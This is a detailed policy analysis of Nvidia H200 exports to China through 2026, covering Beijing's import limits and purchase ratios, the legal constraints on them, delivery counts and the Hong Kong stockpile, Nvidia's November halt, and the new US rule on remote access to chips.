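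Now Beijing admits only 200,000 chips. Companies compete for them until the price inside China reaches 490,000 yuan, at which companies want to buy exactly 200,000. A company with an approval still pays Nvidia 190,000 yuan per chip, so it gains 300,000 yuan on each one it may import. This gain, which economists call a quota rent, totals 60 billion yuan across all the approvals.

Nvidia could take the rent from the approved companies by raising its price, or Beijing could take it by auctioning the approvals. If officials give the approvals out for free, companies have good reason to spend time and money lobbying for them.

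The cap keeps out 300,000 chips. Companies would have valued these at an average of 150,000 yuan more than their price, so China loses 45 billion yuan. A complete ban would cost it 125 billion yuan. In this example, a cap that admits 40% of the chips preserves 64% of the benefit because the buyers who value the chips most get them.

That result depends on the chips reaching those buyers. If officials picked companies at random and nobody could resell or rent out a chip, the cap would preserve only 40% of the benefit. Reselling H200s is difficult because US rules still apply a presumption of denial to transfers between companies inside China. An approved cloud company can rent its chips to others, but only within US limits on remote users. So it matters a good deal whether Chinese officials can distinguish a company that urgently needs H200s from one that has only written a good application.

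### Prices in China in autumn 2026

If Beijing's limit was holding back purchases, the price of an H200 in mainland China should have exceeded the price elsewhere by much more than the cost of shipping and paperwork. The available prices fit this, but most also have other explanations.

The best-documented price is 437,350 yuan per card, from the university procurement result of 21 October. That is 2.3 times what Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers per chip in December. The buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, does research on military aircraft and missiles. It named a local reseller, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, as the supplier. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the result does not confirm delivery or show where the cards came from. The December price was for modules of eight chips, whereas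 these are PCIe cards, which plug into an ordinary server.

This purchase is a poor test of Beijing's cap. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2001, so Washington would almost certainly refuse a licence to supply it, however many chips Beijing let in. A reseller that supplies such a buyer risks US penalties and may well charge extra for that risk. In January the university's cybersecurity school agreed to rent a server with eight H200s for seven months for 441,700 yuan, about the price of one card in October.

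Asking prices for servers are more informative about the wider market, although they come from one unnamed person. That person told Reuters that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

H200 rental prices also rose, by 143% between the start of the year and October, according to a report by the venture-capital firm a16z that 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) summarises. Rents for the newer B200 rose 111%. If purchase prices outside China had risen as fast as H200 rents, they would have reached 2.4 times their earlier level, and a threefold rise in China would be only about 25% larger. The comparison is crude because the periods differ and rents can move faster than purchase prices. Chinese companies that could not import H200s were also renting chips abroad, which may have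 pushed up rents there. Still, the comparison suggests that worldwide demand accounts for much of the increase in China.

Memory explains less of the price increase. 虎嗅网's *英伟达AI服务器涨价超15%* (2026) reports that the contract price of DRAM, the ordinary memory in servers, nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and that memory's share of a server's cost rose from under 10% to 26%. If no other component changed in price, that shift would make a server 22% to 35% more expensive, far short of tripling its price. Nvidia's own price increase of more than 15%, also because of memory, applies only to systems shipping from early 2027.

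Blackwell chips became scarce too. 雷峰网's *B300半年涨三倍* reported in August that the price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, had tripled in half a year. The US had never allowed China to buy the B300, so China's H200 limit cannot have been the main cause of the price rise, though some buyers who could not get H200s may have bought B300s instead.

Asking prices are also a poor benchmark, because a listing doesn't show that anyone bought at that price. One reseller page, ChannelOnline's *Lenovo*, lists a single H200 card at $141,429.67, more than twice what the Chinese university agreed to pay.

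The strongest evidence that Beijing's limit was holding back purchases is the $16 billion of goods held in Hong Kong. Sellers would not normally leave them there while customers just across the border were being quoted triple last year's price. The cap very probably caused some, but not all, of the threefold price rise in mainland China.

An approval was therefore worth a lot of money. A company that imported 10,000 H200s at the December price would have gained about 2.5 billion yuan if the university's price was the going rate. That estimate is probably too high for a bulk buyer.

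### What a purchase ratio costs

Under a purchase ratio, a company can import more H200s as long as it also buys more Chinese chips, so Beijing does not have to fix the number of H200s. In December Reuters reported a proposal to bundle each H200 purchase with a set ratio of domestic chips, according to LexisNexis. Tom's Hardware described a version that would have limited a company's Nvidia purchases in relation to its existing and planned purchases of domestic chips. This second version would have been easier on companies that had already bought heavily from Huawei, because they could count those purchases.

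MLex reported a ratio of 70 Nvidia products to 30 domestic ones, but left unclear whether officials would count chips, money or computing power. The cap would differ greatly depending on which they chose.

The numbers in this second example are also invented. An H200 costs 190,000 yuan and provides one unit of useful computing. A Chinese chip costs 120,000 yuan and provides 0.4 units, so one unit of computing from Chinese chips costs 300,000 yuan. A company free to buy only H200s would pay 190,000 yuan per unit. The table shows what it pays under a 70:30 ratio.

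| What officials count | Chinese chips required per 100 H200s | Cost per unit if the company uses all its chips | Cost per unit if the Chinese chips stand idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 43 | 206,000 yuan | 241,000 yuan |
| Money spent | 68 | 213,000 yuan | 271,000 yuan |
| Computing power | 107 | 223,000 yuan | 319,000 yuan |

In the top row, 100 H200s and 43 Chinese chips cost about 24.1 million yuan and provide about 117 units, or 206,000 yuan a unit. If the company cannot use the Chinese chips, it gets only 100 units for the same money.

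The ratio therefore acts like a tax on the H200, with a rate that depends on how useful the company finds its Chinese chips. A company that can run its chatbot on Huawei hardware and keep its H200s for training pays 8% to 17% more per unit. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing tells companies to pause H200 purchases* suggested this division of work and raised the possibility of a stricter rule requiring equal numbers of foreign and domestic chips. At the invented prices used here, that rule would add 17% to the cost if the company used all its chips and 63% if the Chinese chips sat idle.

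Counting chips is simple, but it rewards a company for buying the cheapest Chinese model and leaving it in a warehouse. The chipmaker would earn revenue but get none of the feedback from engineers that it needs to improve its chips. Counting computing power closes this loophole, although officials would need a measure that chipmakers could not exaggerate in their published specifications.

A ratio helps domestic chipmakers most when H200s are cheap and plentiful. When H200s are scarce, their price can rise enough that companies prefer Chinese chips anyway. At the university's price of 437,350 yuan, an H200 would cost more per unit of computing than the Chinese chip in the example, so companies would choose the Chinese chip for any work it could do, even without a ratio. A ratio can also become a cap if officials count delivered chips. If Huawei could not deliver for a year, a company that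 needs three Huawei chips for every seven H200s would have to wait for its H200s as well.

Beijing has used a similar rule for companies building chip factories, which must prove that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *China expected to approve Nvidia H200 imports this quarter after initial hesitation* (2026). The Decoder credits the rule with helping the equipment maker Naura increase its revenue by 30% in the first half of 2025, but US export controls had already given Chinese factories a strong reason to buy Naura's machines.

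### What Chinese law allows

Beijing could have restricted H200 imports openly. China's Foreign Trade Law, as it stood in January 2026, let the government restrict imports to protect national security or to help establish a particular domestic industry more quickly. The commerce ministry normally publishes a list of restricted goods and controls them with quotas or licences. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, it can also temporarily restrict goods that are not on the list. It has not publicly used either route for the H200.

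Informal guidance is hard for a Chinese company to challenge in court. Companies can sue government bodies over many administrative decisions, but a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court excludes "administrative guidance". A company would have to prove that officials had given it an order and not just advice, and it would probably have no document to show this. It would also be suing regulators whose goodwill it needs for the rest of its business.

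Beijing acted more openly against Micron, another American chipmaker. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and that operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying them.

### Import limits under world trade rules

World trade rules are much stricter than Chinese law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods, generally forbids members from limiting imports by quota, licence or "other measures". A customs block, a national limit and discretionary approvals would all fall under that rule. The treaty also forbids rules that make companies use a set proportion of domestic products, which describes a purchase ratio almost exactly. But it lets governments favour domestic goods when they buy for their own use, so China has more freedom to keep the H200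 out of government offices than out of Alibaba.

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it also promised not to make import approvals depend on whether competing domestic suppliers exist. The reported requirement that companies explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs appears to conflict with that promise.

China's most likely defence is the treaty's security exception, which covers actions a country "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine, but held that panels could check whether such an emergency existed. In 2022 panels rejected the US security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. China could point to its technology conflict with Washington. It would have a better case for keeping American chips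 out of power grids than for making ByteDance buy Huawei chips.

A complaint could succeed without a published rule. In 1988 a GATT panel treated Japan's informal guidance to its chipmakers on export prices as a trade restriction. Japan said the guidance was not binding, but the panel found that companies had strong reasons to comply and that the system depended on government action. In 2015 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a ruling against Argentina over unwritten demands on importers, including that they use more local content. Argentine officials had talked openly about their policy, but Chinese officials have said almost nothing about theirs, so a complainant would need evidence from the companies that attended the meetings, which have strong reasons to keep quiet.

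Nvidia cannot bring a WTO case itself, because only governments can. The United States would be poorly placed to bring one, because it restricts the same chips and insists that each country may judge its own security needs. Even if the United States won, China could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

Officials can also withdraw informal guidance without announcing it publicly. Global Trade Alert gives no end date for the restriction it recorded on 14 January 2026, although Beijing has since let some H200s in.

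## How many chips were approved and delivered after January 2026?

By early November 2026, Chinese internet companies had probably received 30,000 to 50,000 H200s on the mainland with permission from both the US and Chinese governments. Roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. Both figures come from unnamed sources, and the mainland figure is far below the number either government had approved.

News reports often confuse four counts: chips licensed, approved, shipped and installed. A US licence lets Nvidia export up to a certain number of chips to a named company. A Chinese approval lets the company buy them, or in some cases only start negotiating. Chips count as shipped once they leave the United States, even if they get no further than a warehouse in Hong Kong. They can be used only once they are installed in a data centre.

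### The January approvals

Reuters reported in late January, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Beijing had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. This was the first and largest Chinese approval. Other companies were queuing for later batches. One source said the approvals came during Jensen Huang's visit to China that week, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*.

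The sources did not say how the three companies would divide the chips. An equal split would give each about 133,000. But Alibaba and ByteDance had each reportedly been ready to order more than 200,000, so those two could have taken nearly the whole batch.

Officials were still deciding what conditions to attach. A fifth source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning them into purchase orders. The source presumably meant the Chinese approvals, which were the subject of the story, but Nvidia was also arguing with Washington around that time about the terms of ByteDance's US licence. Either issue would have given a buyer reason to wait.

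No chips shipped for months after the reported January approvals. In July, The Information wrote that Beijing "had not yet given local companies permission to buy the chips". But the January reports had some basis, because Reuters had four sources and Bloomberg had reported approval in principle five days earlier. Most likely, officials told the three companies roughly how many chips they could expect, but never settled the terms on which the chips could enter China. The 400,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Beijing was willing to let in.

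Washington might have blocked part of the batch anyway. The Financial Times later reported a US limit of 100,000 chips per company. Under that limit, three companies could have bought at most 300,000, so at least 100,000 of the chips Beijing had approved would not have received a US licence.

### Ten licensed companies and no deliveries

Reuters reported in May, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Engadget lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the online retailer JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn among them. Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips to them.

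These licences cannot all have resulted from the summit. Huang had said on 17 March that Nvidia already had licences for many Chinese customers, and the dispute over ByteDance's terms goes back to January. The new information in May was the number of companies and some of their names.

The ten licensed companies include Foxconn, which builds servers, and Lenovo, which sells them, so at least some of the chips licensed to those two would presumably have gone on to other companies. If all ten had the full allowance of 100,000, Washington had permitted up to a million H200s, but it is unclear whether Foxconn and Lenovo had the same allowance as ByteDance. In mid-July the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes reported that US licences were reaching a broader group of buyers, but that deliveries remained negligible (Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain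 minimal*).

Nvidia confirmed the lack of deliveries in May, when finance chief Colette Kress said the H200 had yet to bring in any revenue from China, according to The Straits Times. She also said the company did not know whether Beijing would let any of the chips in. Her statement is better evidence than most of the available information on the H200 trade, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its sales.

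By May, the US side of the process had largely worked, at least for the big buyers. Nvidia had licences, orders and stock, but it still had no H200 sales in China to report.

### The July plan and Kessler's testimony

On 8 July The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some H200s. Each company had to justify its request, and the total might be fewer than 200,000 chips.

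According to a later Reuters summary on AsiaOne, the chips were for training models, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technology and trade.

The July total was at most half of what Beijing had reportedly approved in January, and more companies would share it. Officials may have cut the number after deciding that the January batch was too generous. Or the January figure may have covered everything the companies could buy, and the July figure only what they could bring to the mainland. The reports do not say where the July chips were supposed to go, which became very important in August.

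On 14 July, Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the first official account of deliveries, but no number. He said that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place" and called the quantity "trivial", as Quaggin reported. "Equivalents" presumably includes AMD's comparable chip, so even the combined total was small. His account covered both Hong Kong and the mainland.

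Kessler had a reason to stress how small the number was, since many of the lawmakers he was addressing opposed the sales. But his bureau issues the licences, and Nvidia's accounts are consistent with his testimony. His testimony and Kress's statement in May together place the first licensed shipments between the spring and the middle of July.

On 26 August Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of that. One per cent would be $890 million, or about 33,000 chips at the $27,000 per chip that Nvidia had planned to charge in December. The true number could be much smaller, because Nvidia gave only an upper bound.

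### The August deliveries

The first sizeable deliveries became public on 18 August, when the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, citing two people familiar with the matter. A few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

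These 20,000 chips would have been worth about $540 million at the December price. They could all have shipped before Nvidia's quarter closed on 26 July without breaking the 1% limit. But Kessler had called shipments trivial less than two weeks before that date, so at least some probably shipped in the following quarter.

For each company, 10,000 chips was a tenth of what Washington allowed. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of the rest of their US allowance off the mainland, and that regulators pointed them towards Hong Kong. Hong Kong has its own customs border, so chips can enter the city without passing through mainland customs.

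This makes the word "approval" harder to interpret. A company might have had permission to bring 10,000 chips to the mainland and keep another 90,000 in Hong Kong, in which case newspapers could correctly describe it as approved for either 10,000 or 100,000.

A company could still train a model on chips in Hong Kong and copy the finished weights to a data centre in Shenzhen or Beijing, as companies already do with chips they rent in Malaysia. But Hong Kong is short of data centres and power, so most companies with permission to use the chips there could only store them.

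The Financial Times also reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters for its early November report that 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong. Three people told Reuters that China had let some chips in over the previous few months, and one of them said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

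Nvidia, the industry ministry, the state planning agency (NDRC), Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 deliveries assumes that "several" means three to five, which is probably right here. It agrees with the August report about ByteDance and Tencent, although the same people may have spoken to both news organisations.

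The 600,000 figure is harder to reconcile with Kessler's statement that only a trivial number had reached China or Hong Kong by 14 July. If both are right, nearly all of the stockpile arrived in the next 16 weeks, at more than 35,000 chips a week. Nvidia had enough chips, with about 600,000 H200s in stock the previous December, but each shipment first had to pass through the United States for its laboratory test.

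The non-refundable 25% tariff on 600,000 chips would also come to about $4 billion at the December price. It would be odd for Nvidia to pay that much in tariffs on chips without a buyer while telling investors to expect no data-centre computing revenue from China.

Chinese companies may have ordered the chips and expected Beijing to let them in after the August deliveries. A US licence names the buyer, so every licensed shipment should have had a customer waiting for it. Some of the chips may instead have reached Hong Kong without going through the United States, which would normally have broken the US rules. The number may also be too high, since two people familiar with a stockpile may know how many chips somebody planned to send there without having counted them.

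### Comparing the counts

On 17 November Nvidia gave the first exact, or nearly exact, figure for its H200 trade with China. Kress, by then also the company's interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She also said it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

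Nvidia's August forecast for that quarter had assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, but the company did make sales there. It beat its overall forecast of $108.0 billion by $7.8 billion, and China accounted for nearly a third of the difference. Those sales were still only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion is about 89,000 H200s. The table sets this beside the other figures.

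| Period in 2026 | What the figure counts | Figure | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late January | Chips Beijing approved for three companies | More than 400,000 | Four unnamed people, to Reuters |
| May | Companies with US licences | About 10 | Reuters |
| Early July | Total that Beijing might approve | Fewer than 200,000 | Two unnamed people, to The Information |
| To 14 July | Chips shipped under US licences | "Very small quantity" | Kessler, on the record |
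| Quarter to 26 July | H200 revenue from China | Under $890 million, or 33,000 chips | Nvidia, on the record |
| Mid-August | Chips delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | About 20,000 | Two unnamed people, to the Financial Times |
| Mid-August | H200s Nvidia held, largely for China | About 500,000 | The Financial Times |
| Quarter to 25 October | Licensed Hopper sales to China | $2.4 billion, or 89,000 chips | Nvidia, on the record |
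| To early November | Chips delivered to several internet companies | About 10,000 each | One unnamed person, to Reuters |
| Early November | Chips stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people, to Reuters |

Nvidia's reported revenue covers roughly 40,000 to 60,000 more chips than the internet companies are known to have received on the mainland. But if Nvidia had sold the entire Hong Kong stockpile at the December price, it would have recorded about $16 billion, nearly seven times what it reported.

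### Who owns the stored chips

Nvidia cannot have recorded sales of most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If all 89,000 chips sold in the October quarter went to Hong Kong rather than the mainland, they and the most that Nvidia could have sold in the July quarter would total about 122,000. That would still leave at least 478,000 chips for which Nvidia had booked no revenue by 25 October.

This is close to the 500,000 H200s that the Financial Times said Nvidia was holding in August. The simplest explanation is that these are largely the same chips, which Nvidia still owned, and that customers or server makers owned the rest. Nvidia's $31.6 billion of inventory on 26 July could include these chips, though the company does not say how much of it was H200s.

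The tariff is the main reason to doubt it. If Nvidia owned the chips when they entered the United States, it had probably paid billions of dollars in tariffs on goods that it might have to take back. Perhaps the buyers had agreed to cover that cost. The buyers could also have had the right to return the chips if Beijing refused entry, in which case Nvidia might not have been able to count the chips as sold.

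The answer affects who lost money when the trade stopped. Nvidia could try to sell any chips it still owned to other buyers, although it would not get the tariff back. A Chinese company that had bought chips outright would own hardware that it could not import into China and that US rules would make hard to resell.

### When Nvidia counts a sale

Under US accounting rules, a company normally records revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer, who may not be the end user. If Nvidia sold H200s to Lenovo in September, it could have recorded the revenue then, even if Lenovo's servers were still in a Hong Kong warehouse in November.

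This could account for most of the 40,000 to 60,000 chips that nobody reported arriving on the mainland. Internet companies may also have taken some directly in Hong Kong, as regulators had told them they could. Those chips would be counted both in Nvidia's revenue and in the stockpile Reuters reported.

Delivery dates could shift a smaller number of chips between quarters. If ByteDance and Tencent received their 20,000 chips in late July, some of that revenue falls in the earlier quarter, which widens the gap in the later one. Chips that Nvidia delivered after 25 October would have the opposite effect, since Reuters' sources could have counted them but the quarter's revenue did not include them.

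### What price Nvidia charged

The figure of 89,000 chips assumes that Nvidia charged the price it had planned in December, but it may have charged more. If it had passed the full 25% tariff on to buyers, each chip would have cost $33,750 and $2.4 billion would have bought about 71,000. Kress said in August that H200 sales to China were lowering Nvidia's profit margins, which suggests that the company was absorbing at least part of the tariff.

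A higher price per chip cannot easily explain the gap with the known deliveries. If $2.4 billion covered only 40,000 chips, Nvidia would have had to charge $60,000 each. A Chinese university agreed in October to pay a reseller about that much per card for two cards, but ByteDance and Tencent were buying 10,000 at a time, directly or through large server makers. Nvidia had planned to charge a different price for bigger orders, presumably a lower one.

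Kress's category, "licensed Hopper data centre products", was also broader than the H200. It could include the GH200, which Nvidia had planned to offer Chinese customers, and the older H20, for which it also had licences. H20 sales probably contributed little, because they had been very weak since 2025. Any GH200 or H20 sales would mean that the revenue covered fewer H200s, bringing that number a bit closer to the reported deliveries.

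Nvidia probably sold 70,000 to 90,000 H200s to Chinese customers in the October quarter. About half may have reached the mainland. The rest were most likely in Hong Kong with customers or server makers, along with about 500,000 more that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold. This estimate fits every figure in the table if the stockpile figure is rounded, but it depends on guesses about unpublished contracts.

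### How many chips were in use

Nobody has published a count of H200s running in China. The big internet companies could have been running at most about 50,000 licensed H200s on the mainland, if "several" meant no more than five. Some of these chips had arrived only weeks before and may not have been running yet.

Universities and smaller companies were also using H200s that came in without permission from the US or Chinese government. Procurement records show a few of these, such as those in a server that Northwestern Polytechnical University agreed to rent in January, when no licensed H200 had reached China. Reuters' sources described the shipments through intermediaries as small but gave no number, so the total could be a few hundred chips or several thousand.

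The stored chips were not in use. Some that customers had bought and installed in Hong Kong may have been running, but there cannot have been many because so little power was available.

### Whether this was the cap that Nikkei described

Nikkei Asia's sources said in January that Beijing would let companies buy some foreign chips but control the total. Beijing broadly did so, admitting some H200s, keeping out most, and asking buyers to justify their requests.

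The deliveries look more like the result of a limit on each company than of a national total. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, and one source said the other large buyers did too. These companies differ in size and AI spending, so they would probably have received different numbers if officials had judged each one's needs separately. Officials more likely picked a standard first batch, perhaps one large enough for a serious training run, and gave it to every company that qualified.

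There is much less evidence that Beijing ever fixed a national total. The reported figures fell from more than 400,000 chips in January to fewer than 200,000 in July, and deliveries to the mainland were at most about a quarter of the July figure. Under an ordinary quota, companies could have kept importing until they reached the limit. They seem to have stopped well short of the reported figures, even though plenty of chips were available just across the border. Either officials had set a much lower limit that no source has reported, or they were letting in one batch at a time and had not decided on the next.

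Other outlets' summaries of Nikkei's report also contained nothing about Hong Kong. By August, where a company kept its chips mattered more than how many it bought. Officials seem to have had few objections to purchases as long as the chips stayed out of mainland data centres, where they would compete with Huawei's. The limit on total purchases described in Reuters' summary of the Nikkei report would also have counted chips kept outside the mainland.

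Nikkei was right about the direction of the policy, but the limits on the mainland were much tighter than "allowing some sales" suggested. Even if all ten companies with US licences had received 10,000 chips each, the total of 100,000 would have been half the maximum that Beijing was reportedly considering in July.

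## Why did Nvidia stop shipping in November 2026, and what has changed since?

Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, its finance chief and then also interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that the company's forecast included no such sales. According to AsiaOne, she did not say whether the decision was permanent.

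The new information was that shipments had stopped. Leaving China out of the forecast would have meant little on its own, because Nvidia had done the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. The halt probably applies to Hong Kong as well as the mainland, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, amid reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Trump later said that, according to the attorney general, officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

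### What could explain the halt

Kress confirmed no explanation, so all of the following are inferences.

Beijing's limits had left Nvidia with little reason to send more chips. About 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong, and the big internet companies had each received only about 10,000 on the mainland. If Beijing had let all ten licensed companies import another 10,000 each, that would have taken only a sixth of the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia or its customer would also have had to pay the 25% tariff on each new chip.

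This does not explain the timing well, because Beijing had been restricting imports since January and Nvidia still made large sales between August and October. Kress had spoken openly about Beijing's approvals in May, so she could have named Beijing as the reason in November. She may not have wanted to offend officials whose approval Nvidia still needed, but her silence is weak evidence of a more awkward reason.

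Political pressure in Washington fits the timing better. The day before the call, BIS issued rules to restrict Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called them the first policy response to the Huang scandal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed them and said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

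Nvidia's board was evidently worried about security too. It had just set up a committee to oversee export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. But Nvidia still had Washington's permission to sell, as the headline indicates. The summary of the new rules lists no change that withdraws the January policy on H200 licences.

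The change of leadership may also have mattered, since Huang had lobbied for months to reopen the trade. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) judged that Nvidia's new management was clearly more cautious about China, but its only evidence is the halt itself, and Kress had been finance chief throughout the H200 sales. Neither AsiaOne nor Caixin reports when the last chips shipped, and if Nvidia stopped shipping before Huang resigned, his departure cannot have been the cause.

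Stopping cost Nvidia little, because the China sales were only about 2% of its revenue and lowered its profit margins. Most likely, Beijing's limits had left Nvidia with little to gain from further shipments, and the scandal then made the political risk outweigh that gain.

### What "Jensen Huang is back" means

According to Nvidia, its board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Jensen Huang as president, chief executive and director, with immediate effect. Kress went back to being only finance chief. On 25 November, The Straits Times ran an article by Kok and colleagues headlined *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*.

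Days before Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, its chair said the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump publicly called for Huang's return the day before Nvidia announced it. The board said it had heard from senior US officials and was confident that reinstating Huang posed no national-security risk.

The shipments did not resume immediately after his return. Nvidia did not mention sales to China in its announcement, and two days later Kok and colleagues still described the H200 shipments as stopped.

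Huang also returned under closer supervision. Independent directors are investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort against him, and others now oversee trade compliance. Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer, a new position. Trump welcomed Huang back but said the company should continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia would "surely double down on compliance" to avoid looking too close to China.

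If Huang's absence was the main cause of the halt, Nvidia should now be able to resume shipping fairly easily. Two days was too short to test that. But if shipments stay stopped for months under Huang, his absence will look like a much weaker explanation.

### The November rules on remote access

Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad because US export law allowed it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to China.

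The new rule mostly closes that route. BIS filed it on 16 November as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and it came into force on 19 November. The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (It says "super intelligence" where most people would say artificial intelligence, because of an executive order.)

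The rule requires a licence for anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese companies include any whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

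The main duties are to obtain licences, check customers and report shipments. The table shows who has to do what.

| Who | What they must do | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exporters and resellers of advanced chips | Check who owns and controls their customers, and get a licence if they know the chips will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | 19 November 2026 |
| Data centres that start serving Chinese companies on that scale after getting the chips | Get a licence for the change of use | 19 November 2026 |
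| Data centres that were already serving them | Get a licence to continue | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Exporters shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Get a licence, or report the shipment if the recipient is an American-owned company | 19 November 2026 |

BIS added the last requirement because it considers those five countries likely places for buyers to divert chips. The requirement applies even if the data centre has no known Chinese customers.

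"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, added up across all the chips involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. For Nvidia's B200, it is 333 chips. That is a lot of computing power for a small company, but very little for training a frontier model. A training run that takes ten thousand H200s a month would take 758 of them about a year.

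Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. It could use those chips to answer users' questions, but training one large model on them would be much harder, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly.

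Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next, are also exempt. ByteDance may therefore be able to keep using large numbers of rented chips to recommend TikTok videos. The same chips can train language models, so the exemption will be hard to police without checking what customers run.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its text also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. If BIS had told the industry since 2009 that renting out computing power was outside its rules, operators could reasonably argue that they relied on that advice. The text says only that existing data centres that miss the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they could lose access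 to new American chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen such a rule come from outside BIS. This suggests that the White House did not want to leave the matter to the bureau that had licensed the H200. But Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may have determined its timing more than its contents.

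### Why rented chips matter more when imports are closed

Renting chips abroad had made Beijing's import limits much less harmful, because companies could train their models in Malaysia while Chinese chipmakers kept more of the market at home. Within three days in November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping and Washington's limits on renting came into force.

Rented chips were by far the larger source of computing power. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would be able to use the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100s in overseas data centres at the end of 2026, according to Kok and colleagues. The H100 and H200 calculate at the same speed and differ mainly in memory, so the projected overseas capacity was at least 20 times that of the 30,000 to 50,000 licensed H200s that had probably reached the mainland.

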